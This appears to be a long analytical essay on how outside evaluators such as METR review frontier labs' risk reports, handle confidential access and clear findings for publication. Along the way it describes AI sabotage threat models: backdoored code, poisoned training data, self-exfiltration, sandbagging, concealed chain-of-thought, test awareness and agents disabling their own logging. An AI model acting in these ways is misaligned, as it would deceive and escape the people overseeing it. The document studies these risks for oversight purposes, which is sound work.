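METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how an evaluator learns what a lab knows and checks what it says. The report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced it as practice for assessments it might later have to produce under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks.

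Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might hide backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, or poison its successors' training data. It might also copy itself out of the company's control, or distort decisions in a government that used it. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic based this conclusion on three general claims. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that on complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it had done, even if told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

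METR's job was to criticise this argument, a narrower task than building its own case about the model. The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the passages it planned to redact. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Soon afterwards Anthropic also sent a draft review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a review is very useful to an outsider with limited time because it shows where people who know the company well think the argument is weak.

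METR also received unredacted samples of data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card. It saw the internal evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy, one of the capability levels in the company's policy.

Some of METR's evidence did not come from Anthropic. METR had already measured how long a task Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 could complete, and Anthropic allowed it to speak to Apollo Research about that group's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Both sources could reveal little about how Anthropic had trained the models, but they let METR check the company's claims about the models' abilities.

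### The assurance checklist

METR had to ask Anthropic about most of what happened inside the company. Near the start of the review, it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model that it wanted the lab to confirm in writing. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each of ten main assumptions and briefly explain its answer. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

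Several items are meant to catch a model that looks weaker than it is. If a model fails at long tasks in METR's tests, this is reassuring only if it was trying and METR's tools were as good as the lab's. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that no training had silently reduced the abilities relevant to the policy's thresholds, that nobody had seen the model sandbag (deliberately perform badly) at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught sandbagging. METR also asked whether its access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen, and whether any abilities depended on a tool or setting that METR didn't have.

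Another group concerns the chain of thought. Evaluators read it for signs of bad intentions, but this works only if the text is a fair guide to what the model is doing. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- the text METR saw was the raw reasoning and not a summary;
- Anthropic had not directly trained the reasoning to be readable or to win human approval;
- the model had not received negative rewards for writing about scheming, deception or reward hacking.

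A related item concerned the computation a model does between one visible token and the next. If a model could plan something complicated there, it would not need to write the plan down, and its chain of thought could look harmless while it planned something harmful.

In the broadest item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Evaluators need a question like this because they can't ask about an invention they've never heard of. Elsewhere on the list, METR gave examples of what it had in mind, including a scratchpad shared between many copies of a model.

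The checklist makes it harder for a lab to mislead evaluators by leaving things out. A lab that wants to hide something has to write a specific falsehood, which an employee might recognise. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, presumably for this reason. But several items cover only "known" reasons for concern, so a lab that hasn't looked for problems can honestly answer no. The person who fills in the form may also not know what colleagues did during training.

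### Five follow-up questions and one interview

METR read the answers alongside the unredacted report and asked for more detail on five subjects.

METR asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, and Anthropic shared some evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of examples of bad behaviour by models, but after talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to catch. It also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it. Anthropic again provided evidence, which METR did not describe in public.

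The third question was about effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a model's training would have needed if methods had not improved. A large jump in effective compute between two models would be a reason to expect a large jump in ability, so Anthropic's estimate was important to its argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about its method. Later it explained how it had estimated the effect of better methods, and whether the model's final score on a coding test fitted the trend from early in its reinforcement learning. METR could not directly verify the estimates, but it considered them material to its assessment. The public never saw them, so on this point readers had to trust METR's assessment, which itself depended on trusting Anthropic.

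METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This is mildly reassuring, though a lack of complaints could also mean that employees didn't feel able to complain.

The fifth question, about the chain of thought, produced the most important result of the review. Anthropic had said in its checklist answers that training put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. Such pressure arises when training rewards or penalises a model partly for what its chain of thought contains. A model that gets a lower score whenever it writes about cheating may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it.

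When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models. METR said its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. So Anthropic had apparently given a wrong answer about its own training because the people answering didn't have all the information, not because it was trying to hide anything.

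This is good evidence that outside questions can improve what a lab knows about itself, but weaker evidence that an evaluator can catch a lab that lies. METR asked a good question, but Anthropic investigated it and reported a result that was inconvenient for its own argument. A less scrupulous company could have repeated its first answer. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

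METR did try to check the answers with staff. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, so that it could compare their accounts with the official one. Anthropic put out an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. Interviewing such employees was sensible, because people who haven't read the official answers can't simply repeat them. It does conflict a little with METR's other request, because employees who read the answers to check them can no longer be interviewed without having seen them.

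METR managed to interview only one employee before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the employee's account and the checklist. But one employee is unlikely to know about everything from training rewards to monitoring, and someone who volunteers to talk about the company's safety report may not be typical. The interview showed that the method could work, but it added very little assurance about Opus 4.

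### What the evidence could support

METR based its final review on the version of the report that Anthropic sent on 26 October, and published the review two days later. An earlier draft of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, and METR said Anthropic had addressed many of its earlier points.

Two of the remaining significant issues involved the chain of thought. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would find it very hard to conceal bad motives, because it would have to work out how to do so without any written reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need to work this out, because training could have made it instinctive not to mention misaligned goals, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without deciding to. The discovery about training pressure made this somewhat more plausible.

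METR's other objection of this kind was to Anthropic's alignment tests, because Opus 4 might have recognised that it was being tested without writing so. Its good behaviour in the tests would then be weaker evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage. METR wanted to know because poisoning training data, for example, might be hard at a company with strong precautions and easy at one with none.

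An expert reader could have made some of METR's smaller criticisms without secret information. Anthropic had cited experiments in which auditors found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that the flaw was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the same auditors would catch a subtle one. Anthropic had also treated its model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into ignoring its rules) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

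Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. I think the objections would have mattered much more for a stronger model. As long as Opus 4 couldn't work reliably for more than a short time, it mattered less whether its reasoning was fully honest, and METR had its own measurements of how long it could work. Evaluators can't rely on that limit with more capable models.

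### What access can't settle

Evaluators may also struggle to interpret the results of their own tests. Suppose a model cheats on some tasks, passing them without doing the work as intended. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the estimate of the model's ability, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is obviously right, because the model might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. The model's raw reasoning can help evaluators spot the cheating, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

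Better access would not remove this difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even in public models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem with claims about safety. Labs don't yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly verify or falsify, so an evaluator can have every document it asks for and still lack a precise claim to check. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is also hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the benchmark.

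### The reviews of 2026

METR kept reviewing Anthropic's risk reports after the 2025 pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, it again received an unredacted report and other private material, this time about Claude Opus 4.6. METR was more critical in May, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) explained alongside the documents that it then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

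METR's 20 October review involved less checking than the one a year earlier. It covered the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The chapter's case rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A careful reader can find faulty reasoning this way, and according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. But a reader can't tell from the report alone whether its facts are true. In 2025, METR found out about the training pressure only because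 it could ask for details.

From mid-August to late October, METR carried out a second, much more extensive project at Anthropic, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, records of code changes, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, compared with one interview in 2025. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

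With this much material, METR could compare different kinds of evidence on the same question. Benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and growth in training compute had not sped up in a way that could explain this. Staff said that AI was helping them enormously. METR found the surveys and interviews hard to interpret, but consistent with progress having doubled in speed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

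The access seems to have changed METR's mind. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. A group that already agreed with the lab would have learned less, or at least would have found it harder to show that it had learned anything.

But more information did not always make METR more certain. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and could have changed again with further information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, and METR wrote that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to fit the evidence together.

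METR used the same access to review the chapter on automated research in the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR needed the private figures to make this correction to the public wording.

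Checking therefore improved considerably between 2025 and November 2026, but only in the project where Anthropic gave METR the data and the time. Even there, METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR thought the two knew more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company. It made sense to use their help, but the people best able to explain the figures therefore worked for the company under review, and a company's figures can be consistent but still incomplete.

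Neither of the autumn projects tested the access that Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR's misalignment reviewers started before that announcement and did not have that access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the acceleration study was also separate from the new arrangement. He wrote that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He also accepted that the company's redactions, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, made it harder for others to check METR's work.

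## Keeping the lab's information confidential

METR has to protect the private material that strengthened its 2026 reviews. A lab that shares an unreleased model's scores has to trust the evaluator's staff not to mention them to a friend or lose a laptop that holds them. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it tries to prevent such leaks.

### METR's internal rules

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which most colleagues can't see. The levels also cover information about METR's relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Slack channels and documents have their level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive something is. Nobody can share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

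METR applies its strictest rules to unreleased models. When a lab gives METR early access to one, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Someone who always uses the codename is less likely to let the real name slip when someone else joins the conversation.

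At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers. The core team can normally see the code for analysing results, but for each evaluation the researchers make a copy that only they can open. Otherwise, a colleague might guess from a change in the code that a new model had an unusual feature.

METR worries mostly about leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. In one-to-one training, new staff practise answering sensitive questions from a colleague playing an outsider, and METR gives them standard responses to use. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. It also warns staff about mundane mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar event that then appears on the screen outside a meeting room.

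Staff can also reveal something by saying that METR has no access to a model. Suppose a journalist asks a METR researcher whether the group is testing new models from four labs. If the researcher says no about three and "I can't discuss that" about the fourth, the journalist learns which lab probably has a model nearly ready. Refusing to answer protects the secret only if researchers also refuse when METR has no access. But this keeps the public from learning which labs don't let METR in, which would be useful to know.

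METR also warns staff about prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events and prices serve as probability estimates. A researcher who has tested an unreleased model may know how well it performs or roughly when the lab will release it. Betting on either would exploit the lab's confidential information, and anyone who recognised the researcher's account could learn from the bet. Avoiding only the questions they have inside knowledge of wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people could also infer something if a regular forecaster suddenly stopped betting on one lab.

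### What staff can say in public

When METR staff comment on labs, they have to rely only on public information and make clear that they are doing so. METR lets them make specific points, for example that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one lab's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. It asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab has anything that comes close to doing a particular task.

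If a METR researcher said that, listeners would reasonably treat it as inside information rather than as an opinion, as they would if a stranger said it. They would also draw their own conclusions if the researcher later stopped saying it. The rule therefore makes sense, but it restricts the people best placed to say how close labs are to building dangerous models, one of the main questions in the public debate, while commentators with no access can say whatever they like about it.

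The rule is particularly awkward for a researcher who knows that the public evidence is out of date. They could comply by citing only that evidence, with the required caveat, but it would be more honest to say nothing, because listeners would be left with an impression the researcher knows to be wrong.

METR makes an exception for official communication, so it can publish broad judgements that its staff can't offer in conversation. It did this in its November 2026 report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. A written report is also likely to be more careful than a remark at a conference. But an official report covers an agreed subject and takes weeks to produce, while a legislator or journalist may need an answer about something else today. As a result, what METR's staff know reaches the public mostly through documents whose contents may depend on the lab's consent.

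The same rules keep knowledge from spreading within METR. According to CNBC (2026), the group has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the few people on a project may have no colleague with the right expertise who can also read the transcripts. A colleague outside the project might notice that the team had misread a model's behaviour, but only if they could see what the model wrote. METR reduces this problem by letting more of its staff see its methods, test tasks and infrastructure, much of which it eventually publishes. Colleagues can therefore criticise the design of a test, even if they can't check the raw results. Most of METR's staff may still know little more about an unreleased model than the public does.

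### The security risks of letting evaluators in

Labs also worry about theft and sabotage, and an evaluator with access to several of them is an attractive target for hackers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, labs and security specialists.

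The authors name seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- compromised credentials, such as a stolen password;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

They treat weaponisation as a possible result of these. Their matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each risk under each of six types of access, which range from querying the model to reaching the computers it runs on.

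The matrix is meant to match precautions to access. For example, an evaluator who can only send queries can't copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but they might find a way around its safeguards and leave the instructions in an unprotected document. A hacker who takes over an evaluator's account could steal the whole model if the evaluator can read the weights, and might be able to remove its safety training if the evaluator can change them. The paper distinguishes between reading and changing a model's internals, and requiring the same precautions for both would make little sense.

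Hurel and colleagues divide their proposed precautions into technical, procedural and contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They base the precautions on ordinary security principles. "Least privilege" means giving people only the access their task requires, and "need-to-know" means giving them only the information it requires. "Data minimisation" means handling no more data than necessary. "Time-bound access" ends on a set date. "Assume breach" means planning as if an intruder will get in, and "proportionality" means matching precautions to the risk.

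METR already follows several of these principles. Its secret copies of code apply the principle of assuming breach by limiting what an intruder could find. It accepts logins to most services only from devices it has approved, and it periodically checks who still has access to what. If an automated security alert remains unresolved for 12 hours, the system escalates it. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a particular date. This gives a lab some reassurance, but it doesn't establish that staff follow the controls over time.

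The RUSI paper drew on consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier labs, and Google supported the project. Its severity ratings are therefore informed judgements, partly from people with an interest in the answer, rather than a count of past leaks. The paper says that its lists of risks and controls are incomplete, and that labs should not use the risks as an excuse for keeping evaluators out. It argues that because nobody has agreed on the risks, labs restrict access out of caution and evaluators lack the information they need. Shared definitions of access and shared security standards would make a vague refusal harder to defend. They would also give evaluators more requirements to meet, which would be easier for METR than for a group with five staff.

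Hurel and colleagues list types of technical access, such as access to models, data and computers. Embedded evaluators also learn by talking to employees, and technical controls do little to keep that information confidential. OpenAI's dispute with three of its researchers in the autumn of 2026 was partly about such conversations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on.

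The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute to an argument about model design. That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. The three researchers worried that such models would be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change, and Balesni wrote a similar one with colleagues at OpenAI. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

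Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, as a contractor METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, a private messaging app. So Greenblatt was helping to investigate OpenAI while campaigning on a question about its most closely guarded designs. That wasn't improper, but it made it harder to tell which conversations were part of the investigation.

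On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. It already had reason to be nervous about security. According to The Free Press Journal, a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings there had recently been arrested. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

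Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

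Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and that she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

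OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

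Korbak acknowledges that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The two sides disagree about whether any secrets reached outsiders and whether OpenAI has given its real reasons for the firings. Outsiders can't settle either question. OpenAI might have to describe the secret to prove a leak, and the researchers can't produce messages that have disappeared to show that they were harmless. METR took part in some of these conversations, but it declined to comment when NPR asked about the firings. Its own rules probably require that, but it leaves the public without METR's account.

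Because of OpenAI's record, many outsiders believe the three safety researchers it fired, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The earlier case is a reason to want more details from OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about what the three safety researchers did.

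Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, the way it did so could make evaluators' work harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are in a dispute with the company, but the worry is understandable. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

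The researchers wrote to OpenAI asking it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it continued to do so, and in November it announced METR as one of its embedded assessors. The protocols published with that announcement have a section on discussions with employees.

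Those protocols partly meet the researchers' request. OpenAI employees on Apollo Research's approved list can now talk to its staff knowing the company permits it. But after the firings, many employees who aren't on the list would probably rather not start a conversation in which Apollo has to involve OpenAI.

### What people carry from one organisation to another

Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had employee-level access at Anthropic before he read OpenAI's logs. A good evaluator will often have had inside access to more than one lab.

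OpenAI's public policy on raising concerns forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for METR or a government institute is therefore still bound by it.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff in effect had to promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reports that the company then apologised, said it would not take away anyone's equity, and released former staff from the promise unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. This matters for evaluators because someone bound by such a promise could hardly write an honest report on OpenAI. Former staff who were released can now share their criticisms with an evaluator, but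 they still can't share the company's trade secrets.

Labs can also withhold secrets from evaluators, as Anthropic generally does with its model architectures. This is more reliable than asking evaluators not to disclose them. METR's project teams work on the same principle, because researchers who haven't seen one lab's information can't reveal it to another.

Rules about experience are much harder to write. Someone who has watched a lab abandon a training method after six months knows not to waste time on it, and no contract can make them forget. Evaluators could give away this kind of knowledge by asking questions. Reusing general questions, like those on METR's assurance checklist, does little harm and probably improves the later review. But suppose an evaluator had learned at one lab about an unusual way for copies of a model to share memory. If they asked a second lab whether its models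 did the same, the engineers there might guess that a competitor had made the idea work, but an evaluator who didn't ask might miss a risk.

Cooling-off periods reduce this problem by giving that knowledge time to go out of date, but they also keep experienced evaluators away from other labs while what they know is still useful.

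## Clearing a report for publication

METR's staff can say little about a lab in conversation, but METR can put much of what they learn into a report. The lab usually reads the report before anyone else. Depending on the agreement, the lab may be able to stop publication, remove some of the text, or only suggest corrections.

### How much to publish

The lab itself normally gets the evaluators' full findings. For everyone else, Charnock and colleagues describe four options.

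The least open option is to publish nothing, so the public never learns that the assessment took place. This protects the lab's secrets and keeps hackers from reading about a weakness. The lab can still fix any problems the evaluators found, but it faces no outside pressure to do so.

The evaluator could instead publish a statement that names the lab and gives the purpose and dates of the review, but no findings. A journalist could then at least ask the lab what the evaluators had found. But people might treat the review itself as good news. A lab that had failed every test could truthfully say that independent experts had examined its safeguards.

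A summary report would add the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limits of their work and their recommendations. It could also include ratings on a standard scale, so that readers could compare labs or follow one lab over time. But it would leave out most of the evidence, and the evaluators and the lab may disagree about what to include. For example, a lab might want to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

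A detailed report would include the evidence and explain how the evaluators got it, what they couldn't resolve, and which terms of their agreement restricted them.

Suppose evaluators discover that a lab's AI agents can switch off the logging of their own commands. The public would learn from a bare statement only that someone had reviewed the lab's controls on agents. Readers of a summary would learn that the logging had a serious weakness and that the lab planned to fix it by June. Readers of a detailed report might also learn that the method worked in nine attempts out of ten, and that nobody could tell from the surviving logs whether an agent had already used it. They could then judge the weakness for themselves, and other labs could check their own logging.

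Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports but acknowledge their drawbacks. A lab will want to remove more from a report that contains more evidence, and the two sides may spend longer discussing it. Redactions can also remove what a reader needs to check a conclusion, so a long, heavily redacted report may be less useful than a careful summary.

### Who has the last word

Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain reports for publication review, in which the lab reads the text and may have to approve it. The lab's powers during this review matter more than the report's length.

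A lab with a right to approve a report can block all of it, while a lab with a right to redact can remove only parts. A lab that gets only a courtesy copy can point out mistakes and ask for changes, which the evaluator is free to refuse. It can also prepare its response to the press.

These powers overlap in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. This came close to a right to approve the report. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a lab block publication of the findings, however detailed, as long as the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of its work.

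A lab can also influence a report without using any of its rights. An evaluator who knows that the lab can block a report may soften a sentence before sending it, and one who hopes to be invited back next year may agree to changes even when the lab was sent a copy only as a courtesy. It is therefore reassuring when a lab makes no changes, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator wrote what it would have written without the review.

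### Anthropic's redactions in 2025

Anthropic removed passages from its pilot sabotage report before publishing it, and also checked METR's review of the report.

Someone who reads a redacted document can't usually tell whether a gap hides a trade secret or an embarrassment. In this case Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the edited one, and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions, as long as its comments revealed nothing confidential. METR assessed them by four tests:

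- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

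METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers know that unmarked passages match what METR read.

Anthropic said it redacted some information because it could help people misuse AI, and some because it was commercially sensitive. METR agreed that everything removed fit at least one of these reasons. It also thought the balance was reasonable, because publishing the details might have helped competitors and would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

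Only two redactions were material to METR's assessment. One covered the comparison of Opus 4 with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, including the estimate of effective compute. The other covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had argued that its conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1, and METR agreed based on information the public couldn't see.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR the compute estimate and some details of how the two models differed, but it did not disclose the estimate or the details. Readers therefore learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on, but not whether the increase in compute was large or small. A materiality statement can do little more than show readers where they have to take the evaluator's word.

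METR's wording of the materiality test is oddly narrow because it covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with the lab. A redacted fact that persuaded METR to agree would matter just as much to a reader. METR's answer went beyond the test, since both redactions it named had supported Anthropic's case.

METR then submitted its own review to Anthropic for publication review, as their mutual NDA required. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review. METR thought this step was reasonable given how sensitive the material was. It had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the process.

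An informal understanding would have offered little protection if METR had found a serious danger. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so Anthropic had little reason to go against the understanding.

### The veto in 2026

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it wrote that Anthropic could veto publication altogether because the two were still piloting the process. METR also wrote that it wanted future publication reviews to cover redactions only.

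Anthropic could veto publication of METR's findings, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. This weakened the veto considerably, because people would have asked what happened to the review if the findings had never appeared.

METR applied the same four tests as in 2025. Anthropic had removed five passages and explained each removal in a footnote. It said four of the removals protected intellectual property. METR found that one of these four passages contained no intellectual property, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much wider category and could also cover news of a safety failure.

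Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also found that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Redactions had mattered somewhat more in 2025, when METR's view of Opus 4.1 depended on the redacted information.

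During publication review, METR reworded one minor criticism because the original wording revealed too much about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its main conclusions depended on the missing information. In the published version, it still objected that the changes were plausibly too significant for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6.

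Besides the redactions, the public didn't see Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions. METR had asked more than two dozen, and some of the answers led it to drop or downgrade a criticism. It marked the dropped criticisms as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that an explanation exists but can't judge whether it would have satisfied them.

Sometimes METR could publish what a lab had told it privately, and the public learned from its review something that the lab's own report had left out. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a secret side task while a monitor watched it. The published result was worrying, but Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR put this in its review. What Anthropic said made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly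 more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report had undetected errors. Anthropic also let METR reveal that an automated check for whether training environments reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them.

### Keeping the first criticisms visible

Clearance also gives the lab time to revise its own report. This is mostly good, since criticism is meant to lead to improvements. But if the evaluator then publishes only its review of the revised version, the public never learns what was wrong with the original.

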